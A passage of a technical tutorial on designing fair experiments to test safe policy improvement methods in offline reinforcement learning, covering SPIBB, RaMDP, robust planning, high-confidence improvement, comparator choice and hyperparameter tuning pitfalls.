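# How to design experiments that test safe reinforcement learning methods

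## What safe reinforcement learning methods promise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The usual aim is to maximize expected reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as covering problems in which the system must also perform reasonably well, or respect safety constraints, during learning or after deployment.

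Most safe reinforcement learning methods give up some performance for safety. They act cautiously where evidence is limited, so they sometimes pass up a better course of action. Researchers test whether this trade-off is worthwhile in simulated environments, where they can compute how good a learned policy is. Many of these experiments are uninformative because the environment is so easy that an algorithm with no safety mechanism does equally well. Designing a better experiment starts with understanding exactly what the methods guarantee and how they work.

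### Decisions, returns and fixed datasets

The standard description of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a robot on a grid of squares, the state is the robot's square and the actions are the four directions. If the floor is slippery, a move to the right sometimes ends one square up or down, and the transition function gives the probability of this.

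A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps before the reward arrives and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps counts for about 0.60, and the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 20 steps. The performance of a policy in an MDP M, written ρ(π, M), is its expected return from the starting state.

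In textbook reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and observes the results, but many applications don't allow this. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, give the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a decision may take years to appear. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, discuss industrial controllers, such as those of gas turbines, where live experimentation could be dangerous. In these cases the algorithm must learn a new policy from a fixed dataset of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, without trying any actions itself. This is called batch or offline reinforcement learning.

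The behaviour policy, π_b, is the existing policy that produced the data, such as a conventional controller or a doctor's habits. Many papers call it "the baseline", which can be confusing because elsewhere in machine learning a baseline is any algorithm that a new method is compared with in a benchmark. "Comparator" is a clearer word for those algorithms.

### What "safe" can mean

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that treating safety as a single concept is a common mistake. The mistake is serious for an experimenter because a test built for one meaning of safety can be worthless for another.

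Chance can make a policy dangerous even when the MDP is perfectly known, because returns vary from run to run and a policy with an excellent average may occasionally do terribly. García and Fernández reproduce a small example with two policies whose expected returns are 311 + 2γ and 310 + 2γ. The first policy's worst return is 44 + 2γ, while the second's return never falls below 310 + 2γ. An algorithm that maximises expected return picks the first policy, and one that maximises the worst outcome picks the second. More data would not settle the choice, because the risks are already known and the two criteria weigh them differently.

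Other work has the agent maximise expected return subject to constraints of the form h ≤ α, where h might be the expected number of collisions and α the number an operator will tolerate. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats constraints on behaviour or outcomes as the typical form of safe reinforcement learning.

Another problem is hazardous exploration, where the harm happens while the agent is still learning. For example, a robot helicopter could crash in its first hour of practice and be unable to continue. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm draws a finite set of plausible models of the system's dynamics and, from the start of learning, permits only behaviour that satisfies the constraints in all of them.

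The remaining meaning of "safe", and the main one for fixed datasets, concerns uncertainty about the model. The algorithm must estimate P and R from limited data, so a policy that looks excellent under the estimates may be poor in the real environment. Unlike the risk from chance events, this risk shrinks as data accumulate. Laroche and colleagues and Scholl and colleagues both say they use "safe" in this sense. The meanings overlap in practice. For example, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues reasons about uncertain models to guard against hazards during exploration.

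### The ordinary learner and how it goes wrong

Write N(s, a) for the state-action count, the number of times the dataset shows action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) for the number of those times that the next state was s′. The maximum-likelihood model sets each transition probability to the observed frequency,

P̂(s′|s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),

and each reward to the observed average. The ordinary learner builds this model, finds the optimal policy in it and returns that policy. Laroche and colleagues call the procedure "Basic RL". Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, call it solving the simulator, and they point out that nothing guarantees the safety of the result. (Where the count is zero the formula is undefined, so the programmer has to supply a value. Laroche and colleagues assign untried actions the lowest value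 possible.)

A few badly sampled actions can ruin a policy that rests on thousands of good observations elsewhere. Suppose an action reaches the goal half the time, and the dataset contains two independent attempts. With probability 1/4 both attempts succeeded, and the model's estimated success rate for the action is then 100%. If the environment contains ten such actions, the probability that at least one of them looks perfect is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%. The optimiser tends to choose that action because it searches for the highest estimated return. Estimates may be too low as often as they are too high, but maximisation favours the ones that are too high.

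### The promise itself

Safe policy improvement means producing a policy π that satisfies

P( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The margin ζ is the largest drop in performance from the behaviour policy that the user will tolerate, and δ is the maximum allowed probability that the method exceeds this margin. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the new policy may perform more than 0.1 below the behaviour policy at most one time in twenty.

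A one-in-twenty chance of failure can refer to possible environments or to possible datasets. Laroche and colleagues fix the dataset and treat the environment as uncertain, so the probability is taken over the possible MDPs, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines safety as a property of the algorithm, with the environment fixed and the dataset varying. The user sets a performance floor, which may be the behaviour policy's own performance, and the algorithm is safe if the probability that it returns a policy below the floor is at most δ. An experimenter can measure this failure rate over datasets by drawing thousands of them from one simulated environment. Testing the guarantee over environments requires drawing environments too, from whatever prior the method assumes.

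These methods promise only a minimum level of performance. An algorithm that ignores the data and returns the behaviour policy π_b always keeps that promise, with ζ = 0. A useful method must also improve on π_b when the data allow, so an experiment has to measure both whether the method meets the minimum and how much it improves on π_b.

### How the conservative methods work

Scholl and colleagues sort many of these algorithms by how they handle an uncertain state-action pair. Some lower its estimated value, so the optimiser is less likely to choose it. Others leave the estimates unchanged and restrict the policies the optimiser can choose from.

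Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping, or SPIBB, restricts the policies. The user sets a threshold N∧. Wherever the state-action count falls below it, the new policy must copy the behaviour policy:

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) whenever N(s, a) < N∧.

The remaining probability in that state goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. The method therefore requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities. A relaxed variant replaces the equality with π(a|s) ≤ π_b(a|s), so the new policy may take a poorly sampled action less often than the behaviour policy does, but never more often.

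Laroche and colleagues illustrate the two rules with a single state and four actions. The table adds the ordinary learner's choice and a last row with the average estimated value under each policy.

| Action | Estimated value | Count below threshold? | Behaviour policy | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB | Ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 2 | no | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
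| a3 | 3 | no | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| a4 | 4 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average estimated value | | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Action a4 has the highest estimated value, so the ordinary learner always chooses it. SPIBB keeps the behaviour policy's probabilities for a4 (0.2) and a1 (0.1), because both actions have too few observations to support their estimates. It can reassign only the 0.7 that the behaviour policy spread over a2 and a3, and it gives all of that to a3. The relaxed variant also moves a1's share to a3, because a1 has a low estimated value. According to the estimates, SPIBB's policy is worth a full point less than the ordinary learner's. That loss is real if the estimate for a4 is right. But if a4 is really worth −10, the ordinary learner takes a disastrous action every time, while SPIBB takes it only as often as the behaviour policy already did.

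SPIBB has a proof of safe policy improvement, since each change it makes rests on at least N∧ observations. The relaxed variant has no such proof, because the low estimate for a1 comes from the same scarce data as the high estimate for a4. Laroche and colleagues nevertheless found the relaxed variant safer than SPIBB in most of their experiments. SPIBB becomes the ordinary learner when the threshold N∧ is zero and reproduces the behaviour policy when it is infinite.

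The reward-adjusted MDP, RaMDP for short, lowers values. It subtracts a penalty from every estimated reward,

R̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) − κ/√N(s, a),

and then solves the resulting MDP in the ordinary way. The square root is there because the error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A pair with 4 observations loses κ/2 and a pair with 100 loses κ/10. Since the penalty sits in the reward, planning carries it backwards, and a route through many poorly sampled states collects a penalty at each step. A big enough estimated prize can still outweigh all of it, which cannot happen under SPIBB's rule.

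Petrik and colleagues, who introduced the method, derived the penalty from a bound on the model's error. As long as the bound holds, a policy's performance in the penalised model never exceeds its true performance. Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld where the only reward is 1, for which the theory required κ = 100. They instead searched for a value of κ that worked, which makes the algorithm usable but removes the guarantee.

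Worst-case planning in a robust MDP takes the error bound more literally. Around the maximum-likelihood model it draws an uncertainty set Ξ, which contains every model whose transition probabilities lie within a distance e(s, a) of the estimates, the distance being the sum of the absolute differences. If the estimate says 0.8 for success and 0.2 for failure and e = 0.4, the set includes every success probability from 0.6 up to 1. The allowed distance shrinks with the count, again as 1/√N. The method then chooses

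π = argmax over π of min over M in Ξ of ρ(π, M),

the policy whose performance is best when the least favourable model in the set turns out to be true.

That rule doesn't take the behaviour policy into account, so Petrik and colleagues describe a final check that accepts the new policy only if its worst case beats the behaviour policy's best case, and otherwise keeps the behaviour policy. The check is sound but very strict, because it evaluates the two policies under different models. In one of their examples, the optimal policy earns 11 or −9 depending on which model is true, and the behaviour policy earns 10 or −10. The optimal policy is better by 1 under either model, yet it fails the check because −9 is less than 10. Comparing both policies within the same model would fix this, but Petrik and colleagues proved that solving that problem exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is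 known or expected. RaMDP in its original form uses a similar check. Laroche and colleagues report both methods without the check because no new policy ever passed it in their experiments, so their comparisons test only the cautious planning step.

High-confidence policy improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, needs no model of the environment. It asks how a candidate policy would have fared on the recorded trajectories, and answers by importance sampling. Each trajectory's return is multiplied by the weight

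w = product over t of π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t),

which is large when the candidate would have been more likely than the behaviour policy to act as the record shows. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the candidate would take. From the n weighted returns, with mean X̄ and standard deviation σ, the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound. One version uses Student's t-distribution:

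X̄ − (σ/√n) · t(1 − δ, n − 1).

If the bound meets the user's minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate policy. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the behaviour policy stays in place.

An algorithm that tests two candidates on the same data, each with error probability δ, can be wrong with probability up to 2δ, and a search through thousands of candidates would make the bound meaningless. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the trajectories to find one candidate and test it once on the rest. They call the t-distribution version "semi-safe" because it assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. A version based on a concentration inequality avoids this assumption but needs more data. The weakness of all versions is that a handful of trajectories with very large weights can dominate the average. For example, if the candidate is twice as likely as the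 behaviour policy to take each of ten recorded actions, that trajectory has a weight of 1,024.

### Scoring a learned policy

Normalised performance is (ρ(π) − ρ(π_b)) / (ρ_opt − ρ(π_b)), where ρ(π), ρ(π_b) and ρ_opt are the performance of the learned, behaviour and optimal policies. The experimenter computes all three in the true environment. The score is 0 for the behaviour policy, 1 for the optimal policy, and negative if the learned policy performs worse than the behaviour policy.

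Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average performance over the worst x% of runs. For example, the 1% CVaR of 100,000 runs is the mean of the worst 1,000. In these experiments, a run is one dataset and the policy learned from it, scored by the policy's expected return. Expected return averages out the luck involved in using a policy, so a low CVaR points to bad policies.

### Where the methods part

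All of these mechanisms have less effect as the data grow. Once each count passes the threshold, SPIBB stops copying the behaviour policy. The penalty κ/√N goes to zero, the robust method's uncertainty set shrinks towards the true model, and the confidence bound rises towards the estimate. The ordinary learner also becomes safe with enough data. Laroche and colleagues, building on a theorem of Petrik and colleagues, give a count which, if every state-action pair reaches it, puts the ordinary learner's policy within ζ of the optimal one with probability 1 − δ, and therefore no more than ζ below the behaviour policy. In an experiment with this much data, every sensible method will score about the same, whether or not caution helps when data are scarce.

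With very little data, SPIBB returns the behaviour policy nearly unchanged, and high-confidence policy improvement returns no policy. The ordinary learner may well do badly in comparison, but simply keeping the behaviour policy would look as good as either safe method.

A test of caution has to fall between these two regions, with enough data to make a real improvement possible but so few observations of some actions that the ordinary learner can badly overestimate their value. Dataset size alone does not determine whether a test meets both conditions. If the behaviour policy takes an action once in a thousand visits to a state, ten thousand visits yield about ten observations of it, and the ordinary learner will still base its policy on those ten if their outcomes happen to be good.

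## What the safe method has to beat

It is better to choose the pass conditions before building the environment, because an experimenter who chooses them afterwards can usually find some measure on which a cautious method looks good. A safe method should have to meet two conditions.

The floor condition tests the safe policy improvement guarantee by counting failures over many simulated datasets. The learned policy may perform more than ζ below the behaviour policy in at most a fraction δ of runs. The comparison condition requires the method to beat an ordinary learner trained on the same datasets. Before running anything, the experimenter writes down the performance measure, the dataset sizes and the margin that will count as a win.

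A method can meet the floor condition by returning the behaviour policy unchanged, and some methods do. When Laroche and colleagues ran worst-case planning with its acceptance check on a grid of 25 squares, the algorithm returned the behaviour policy for every dataset smaller than 50,000 trajectories, so it was safe on those datasets but improved nothing. The equivalent in constrained online learning is a robot that avoids collisions by never moving.

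The comparison condition is just as easy to meet when the ordinary learner fails. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 10,000 recorded transitions from a simulated helicopter task. The plain network's policies were terrible. Adding RaMDP's penalty for rarely seen actions improved the results slightly, but they stayed far below the behaviour policy. Someone who compared only the two learners would conclude that caution helps, but an operator would keep the existing controller rather than use either.

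### Averages or worst runs

The hardest choice in the comparison condition is whether the safe method must win on average or only in the worst runs. Suppose the ordinary learner's normalised performance is 0.6 in 98% of runs and −5 in the other 2%, while the safe method's is 0.4 in every run. The ordinary learner has the higher mean, 0.49 to 0.40, but the safe method has the higher 1% CVaR (the mean over the worst 1% of runs), 0.4 to −5.

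The argument for judging safe methods by their mean reward is that a well-designed reward already penalises disasters. If −5 correctly reflects how bad a failed run is, the mean already includes that harm, and an organisation that retrains its controllers hundreds of times will do better with the ordinary learner. A safe method with a lower mean gives up average reward for protection against bad runs, which not everyone needs.

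One argument against requiring a higher average is that each user has one dataset and deploys one policy, so nobody receives the average over 100,000 datasets. Laroche and colleagues are concerned with systems that run on many devices at once and that engineers cannot patch quickly, so a bad update can do damage for a long time. The reward may also penalize a disaster too lightly if its designer never thought of it. Finally, the method guarantees a minimum level of performance, so requiring a higher average tests it on something it doesn't guarantee.

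The argument for comparing worst runs seems stronger for methods meant to guarantee a minimum level of performance. But the behaviour policy scores 0 in every run, so in the example it also beats the ordinary learner's CVaR of −5, and a method that returned it unchanged would pass both conditions. An experimenter who chooses a worst-run measure must therefore also require that the method improve on the behaviour policy by a stated amount on average, and should report how much average performance the method gives up against the ordinary learner.

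The level of the CVaR should also match δ. In the example, the ordinary learner fails in 2% of runs, so it satisfies the guarantee at δ = 0.05 without any safety mechanism. A user who is concerned only with meeting the guarantee needs a safety mechanism only if δ is below 0.02.

Which method comes out ahead can depend on the measure. In both benchmarks that Scholl and colleagues used, the methods that lower the value of uncertain actions generally led on the mean, and the methods that restrict the policy generally led on the 1% CVaR. Anyone who picked the measure after seeing those results could have declared either group better. Several of the cautious methods also beat the ordinary learner on the mean, and Scholl and colleagues suggest this may be because allowing for uncertainty helps average performance too. So a cautious method can meet a demand for a higher average, and the case for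 it is stronger if it does.

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, report measures that reveal when a method does nothing. They study one-step decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, and their algorithm falls back on the existing policy where the evidence is weak. They measure how often each method returns a policy worse than the existing one (the mistake rate), how often it returns a strictly better one (the improvement rate), and how much value it gains. A method that always returns the existing policy has a mistake rate of zero, but its improvement rate is also zero. Dataset sizes should be in the plan too, because they can change which method does better. In this study, a simpler comparison method beat their algorithm with 500 records or fewer, but their algorithm did better with 1,000 or more.

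### The comparators

A single comparator cannot show where a safe method's advantage comes from. The table lists six and the question that each one answers.

| Comparator | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Unchanged behaviour policy | Whether the new policy is worth deploying at all |
| Imitation of the data | How much of the gain needs no learning from rewards |
| Competent ordinary learner | Whether caution does better than acting on the best estimate |
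| Safe method with its caution switched off | The effect of the safety mechanism alone |
| Simple penalty without guarantees | Whether a more elaborate mechanism is worth its complexity |
| Planner that knows the true environment | How much improvement was possible |

Comparing against imitation matters because behaviour policies in experiments usually include deliberate randomness, and removing it can look like learning. Wet Chicken, one of the benchmarks used by Scholl and colleagues, simulates a boat that earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. In one experiment, the behaviour policy took a random action 20% of the time and scored 29.5. A method called DUIPI, which lowers each action's estimated value by a multiple ξ of its estimated standard deviation, scored 29.7 in its worst 1% of runs on datasets of up to 50,000 steps. Scholl and colleagues found that it was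 only reproducing the behaviour policy without the random actions. An imitator that takes the most frequent recorded action in each state should score about the same without using the rewards.

Some safe methods make it simple to switch off the caution. SPIBB with a threshold of N∧ = 0 is the ordinary learner, and so is RaMDP with κ = 0. Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, notes that RaMDP differs from the ordinary learner only in the penalty it applies to the reward, so the difference between their scores measures only the effect of that penalty. Setting κ = 0 is also a quick way to test the code. If RaMDP then gives a different policy from a separately written ordinary learner on the same dataset, one of them probably has a bug or they treat unseen actions differently.

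High-confidence policy improvement needs two baselines, because it holds back part of the data for its safety test. One is the same method without the test, which still learns from only part of the data. The other is an ordinary learner trained on all of it. The difference between these baselines shows the effect of splitting the data, and the difference between the full method and the untested version shows the effect of the test. Sawarni and colleagues instead include a safety test in their main comparator. It picks the decision rule with the highest estimated value, as an ordinary learner would, and then applies the same kind of test as their own algorithm. Since both methods have a test, a difference between their results comes from how they propose candidates.

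For the simple penalty, RaMDP with a hand-picked κ will do. Scholl and colleagues also use a cruder rule called R-MIN, which gives the worst possible value to every action with a count at or below a threshold. R-MIN is a good baseline to compare with SPIBB because both use a count threshold, but R-MIN avoids rare actions while SPIBB takes them as often as the behaviour policy did. If R-MIN performs as well as SPIBB, then falling back on the behaviour policy added nothing in that environment.

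A planner given the true environment scores 1 on the normalised performance scale. (In tests of run-time harm limits, a guardrail given the true probability of harm plays the same role.) If this planner barely improves on the behaviour policy, no method can pass and the experimenter should change the environment. For SPIBB, the best policy in the true environment that still obeys SPIBB's restriction is also worth computing. The gap between 1 and this policy's score is the performance lost to the restriction, and the gap between this policy's score and SPIBB's actual score is the performance lost to bad estimates.

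### Comparators weakened by accident

An ordinary learner needs a value for actions that never appear in the data, and a bad choice can ruin its performance. Laroche and colleagues tried an optimistic starting value (the highest possible return) and a pessimistic one (the negative of that return). The optimistic value led to "awful performances", so they used the pessimistic one in all their reported results.

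Optimism fails on the grid because the learner prefers almost any untried action to a known route to the goal. After discounting, a goal ten steps away is worth about 0.60, while an untried action with an optimistic value is worth at least 1 immediately. In online learning, optimism is a reasonable way to explore because the learner tries the action, finds that it is worthless and corrects the estimate. With a fixed dataset, the learner can't try the action, so it never corrects the estimate.

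If Laroche and colleagues had kept the optimistic values, SPIBB would have won by a huge margin, and the result would have shown almost nothing about SPIBB. An ordinary learner with pessimistic values is slightly cautious because it avoids actions with no observations. But it still treats a single lucky observation of an action as fully reliable, and the outcome of the comparison should depend on that error.

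The same problem can affect a cautious baseline. In experiments by Scholl and colleagues, DUIPI could choose actions that were absent from the data because of how it estimated transition probabilities. They added a check that sets the probability of such actions to zero wherever possible, found a strong improvement, and used only the corrected version afterwards. A team that missed this problem would have reported that DUIPI was unsafe. Every method in an experiment should use the same rule for unseen actions, unless the method's own definition requires a different one.

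### Equal information

All methods in a comparison should start with the same information, but safe methods often need information that an ordinary learner does not. SPIBB needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and other methods need to know that policy's performance. The original theory of RaMDP assumes that the true rewards are known. Laroche and colleagues removed this advantage by having RaMDP estimate the rewards from the data.

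If a method needs extra information, the ordinary learner should get it too. For example, an ordinary learner that knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities can follow that policy in states that the dataset never visits. Alternatively, the experimenter can withhold the information from every method. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known behaviour policy but notes that an estimate from the dataset can replace it. Running SPIBB with the known policy and again with the estimate shows how much of its advantage depends on an exact record of the behaviour policy, which a hospital, for example, is unlikely to have.

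A fair comparison also gives both methods the same knowledge about the environment. The method in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses structure in the environment to reduce the amount of data it needs. Comparing it with an ordinary learner that fits its model using the same structure would show what the safety mechanism contributes.

With Bayesian methods the extra information is the prior. A common prior for unknown transition probabilities, the Dirichlet distribution, works like a stock of imaginary observations. If α(s′|s, a) is the number of imaginary transitions to s′, an ordinary learner can use the same prior by setting

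P̂(s′|s, a) = (N(s, a, s′) + α(s′|s, a)) / (N(s, a) + Σ α),

where the sum runs over all next states, and then acting optimally in that model. A Bayesian safe method that beats this learner has gained something from its caution. If it beats only a learner without a prior, the gain may come entirely from good imaginary data.

Information can also leak in through the behaviour policy. One benchmark of randomly generated environments builds its behaviour policy by adding noise to the true optimal action values, so a method that copies this policy picks up some information about the optimal policy. Scholl and colleagues countered this by turning an ordinary state in each environment into a second goal after building the behaviour policy, which therefore did not take the new goal into account.

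### How tuning lets the truth in

Tuning is usually the largest leak. Most conservative methods have a setting that controls how cautious they are, and it can heavily affect the results. Laroche and colleagues tried 21 values of RaMDP's penalty κ, from 0.0001 to 100. On their grid, RaMDP worked well at 0.003, but changing κ by a third in either direction lost the benefit. At 0.002 and below it behaved like the ordinary learner, and at 0.004 and above it was too cautious to approach the goal.

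The best settings also differed between benchmarks. Scholl and colleagues searched for the best value of each method's setting and found κ = 0.05 for random environments and κ = 2 for Wet Chicken, a factor of 40. Part of that difference comes from the reward scale, because κ is subtracted from rewards and the largest reward in Wet Chicken is 4 rather than 1. Adjusting for scale still leaves a factor of 10. DUIPI's ξ rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The count thresholds changed less, with SPIBB's falling from 10 to 7 and R-MIN's staying at 3.

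These differences can change how one reads a published comparison. Laroche and colleagues also tested RaMDP at κ = 0.003 in random environments and found it clearly unsafe there. Scholl and colleagues, searching for the best value on a modified version of the same benchmark, chose a κ about 17 times larger. RaMDP's poor results in the earlier study may therefore be partly due to the κ used, although even with the larger value it did worse than the restricting methods in the worst 1% of runs.

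Tuning a safe method for performance can remove what makes it safe. For high-confidence policy improvement, Laroche and colleagues tried values of δ from 0.1 to 1 and kept 0.9 as the best compromise, which means a stated confidence of only 10%. The method's lower bound subtracts t(1 − δ, n − 1) standard errors from the estimate, and the t term is zero at δ = 0.5 and negative above it. At δ = 0.9 it is about −1.28 for a large sample, so, taken literally, the formula places the "lower" bound 1.28 standard errors above the estimate. It then favours candidates with noisy estimates instead of penalising them. Similarly, when Scholl and colleagues tuned their provably safe variant of SPIBB for performance, the search chose δ = 1, where the theorem's lower bound on the probability of safety is zero.

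Both teams chose their settings by scoring policies in the true environment. This invalidates the claim of safety, because the guarantee is about a procedure that starts with one dataset and ends with one policy. To repeat the teams' procedure, a user would need access to the true environment. A user with that access doesn't need a safe method, because they could measure the ordinary learner's policy and the behaviour policy there and deploy the better one.

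Such tuning also biases the comparison against the ordinary learner. If the search over SPIBB's threshold includes both zero (the ordinary learner) and infinity (the behaviour policy) and keeps the setting with the best score on the test runs, the tuned method cannot score below either of them on that measure, even if no setting in between is any better. The ordinary learner gets only one attempt. At a minimum, it should get as many tries with its own settings, such as the weight of a prior.

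Tuning on the truth is still useful because it shows how well a mechanism could do with ideal settings, and both teams state openly what they did. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses back at stops, picked its settings this way at first and describes the approach as common in offline reinforcement learning. The scores belong in the results, labelled as an upper reference, next to scores from settings that a real user could have chosen.

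### Tuning without the true environment

The strictest option is to compute the setting from the guarantee. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* describes how to find SPIBB's threshold from ζ and δ by binary search. This keeps the guarantee intact, but the threshold can be too high to be useful. In Wet Chicken, which has 25 states, Scholl and colleagues calculated a threshold of over 1.8 million observations per state-action pair, at which SPIBB returns the behaviour policy.

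A more practical option is to tune on one group of simulated environments, freeze the setting, and test on environments not used for tuning. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a related rule. It defines a method as an algorithm together with a range for each hyperparameter (a setting that the user chooses rather than one the algorithm learns), and requires the ranges to stay the same across datasets. Fragile methods would do worse under this rule, as they should. For example, a range for κ that covered both the grid and Wet Chicken would have to run from about 0.002 to 2. The interval from 0.002 to 0.004 is a tenth of that range on a logarithmic scale, so at least nine in ten random draws would miss the values that work on the grid.

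The experimenter can also choose the setting using only the dataset, as a real user would have to. The bus study does this in its later experiments by training policies under many settings and picking the one with the highest average value, as estimated at the end of training by the learner's own critic (the component that estimates values). This kind of score has a serious weakness for safe methods. The ordinary learner's policy is by definition the best one in the maximum-likelihood model, so choosing SPIBB's threshold by estimated value in that model will always favour N∧ = 0, which turns the caution off. A critic trained to be pessimistic is less prone to this problem, but its score still comes from the same data that produced the errors.

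A separate scoring model is one way to avoid the problem. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) fits a nearest-neighbour model, which uses the most similar recorded cases to predict what will happen, and uses it only to score settings. The agent in that work then learns online, but the idea also applies to fixed datasets if the scoring model uses records that the learner has not seen.

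Scoring methods can have settings of their own, and tuning those settings online causes the same leak again. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about fitted Q evaluation, a standard way of estimating a policy's value from recorded data, which needs online tuning. The paper's alternative, TOReL, tunes using only the dataset. On a simulated walking robot, a tuner that could try policies in the environment never matched TOReL's result within its budget of trials. This is good evidence that offline tuning can lead to good performance, but a safety experiment would also have to measure whether the chosen policy stays above a floor.

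Sawarni and colleagues show how to tune a method while keeping a guarantee. They train one candidate for each of five levels of caution on part of the data and test the candidates on the rest, each at error probability δ/5 instead of δ. They return the first candidate that shows a reliable improvement over the existing policy. At δ = 0.05, a single candidate must beat the existing policy by 1.645 standard errors, while each of five must beat it by 2.326. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, trying five settings takes about twice as much test data to detect the same improvement. Their decisions have only one step. Over long sequences, the importance weights make the estimates far noisier, and the same correction takes more additional test data.

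Some users can run a few trials in the real system. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* simulates this by allowing a fixed number of episodes before deployment, during which a bandit algorithm (one that shifts its trials towards the options that have done best so far) selects the final policy. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a limited number of trials between comparing candidate policies and improving them. Each trial runs an unproven policy in the real system, so a safety test should count any harm it does against the method, just like harm after deployment.

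## Making data scarce relative to the number of states

Caution can't help much if the ordinary learner rarely makes costly mistakes. The most dependable way to make that learner fail is to give it many actions and only a few observations of each.

### How a bad action comes to look best

Suppose that, for a single decision, the behaviour policy has taken one action so often that the ordinary learner estimates its 60% success rate almost exactly. Every alternative succeeds 30% of the time, and the dataset contains two trials of each. An alternative looks better than the known action only if both of its trials succeeded, which has probability 0.3², or 0.09, since one success in two gives an estimate of 50%. The probability that at least one alternative succeeded in both trials is 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%, with ten alternatives and about 99% with 50. When this happens, the ordinary learner switches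 from an action that works 60% of the time to one that works 30% of the time.

With ten trials each, an alternative looks better only if it succeeds at least seven times, which happens about 1% of the time. The table gives the probability that the ordinary learner picks a bad action.

| Trials of each alternative | 1 alternative | 10 alternatives | 50 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 61% | 99% |
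| 10 | 1.1% | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 6% |

Dataset size alone is a poor guide to the chance of a mistake. A hundred trials spread over ten alternatives leave a 10% chance of a mistake, while the same hundred trials spread over 50 alternatives leave a 99% chance.

The average number of trials per action can mislead too. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) describes a problem with 1,000 actions. The first succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials in the dataset. The other 999 succeed 1% of the time and have one trial each. At least one of those 999 trials almost certainly succeeded (the probability that none did is about 0.00004), so some bad action has an estimated success rate of 100%. The ordinary learner picks that action and succeeds 1% of the time instead of 99%. The dataset averages about 11 trials per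 action, which sounds adequate, but all but one of the actions have only a single trial.

### What caution gives up

If the alternatives truly succeed 90% of the time and nothing else changes, the ordinary learner almost certainly finds at least one of the ten that succeeded in both trials. It picks that action and succeeds 90% of the time. A method that refuses any action with fewer than five observations stays with the known action and succeeds 60% of the time. The count threshold therefore lowers the success rate by 0.3 in practically every run, whereas it raised the rate by 0.3 in 61% of runs when the alternatives were bad. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, a method that penalises uncertainty avoids poorly sampled regions even when their true value is high.

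An alternative with two successes in two trials looks the same in the data whether its true rate is 30% or 90%. Whether to trust it depends on how common good alternatives are. If a fraction q of them succeed 90% of the time and the rest 30%, then the share of good ones among those with a perfect record is

0.81q / (0.81q + 0.09(1 − q)) = 9q / (1 + 8q).

Picking one of them beats the known action on average when this share is above one half, which happens when q, the fraction of alternatives that are good, is above 0.1. The ordinary learner then has the higher average in this example, even though each estimate is based on only two trials.

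The experimenter can therefore decide which method wins by choosing q. If every rarely tried action is a trap, a cautious method is bound to win. For a fair test, the experimenter should state how many of the rarely tried actions are good and include values of q on both sides of the break-even point.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, study a case where the dataset covers only one of two actions. The observed action gives a reward half the time, and the agent chooses 100 times. A cautious agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty takes the observed action every time, however good the other one is. Their own agent trains on a range of plausible models, briefly tries the unseen action after deployment, and then settles on whichever is better. It did slightly worse than the cautious agent when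 the unseen action was worse, and clearly better when the unseen action was better.

Unlike an ordinary learner, this agent keeps adapting after deployment, and any harm from its trials counts against it. But where users can tolerate a few bad trials, experiments should also compare a cautious method with this kind of agent.

### The quantity to vary

In a problem with many states, the number of observations of a state-action pair is approximately

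N(s, a) ≈ m · d(s) · π_b(a|s),

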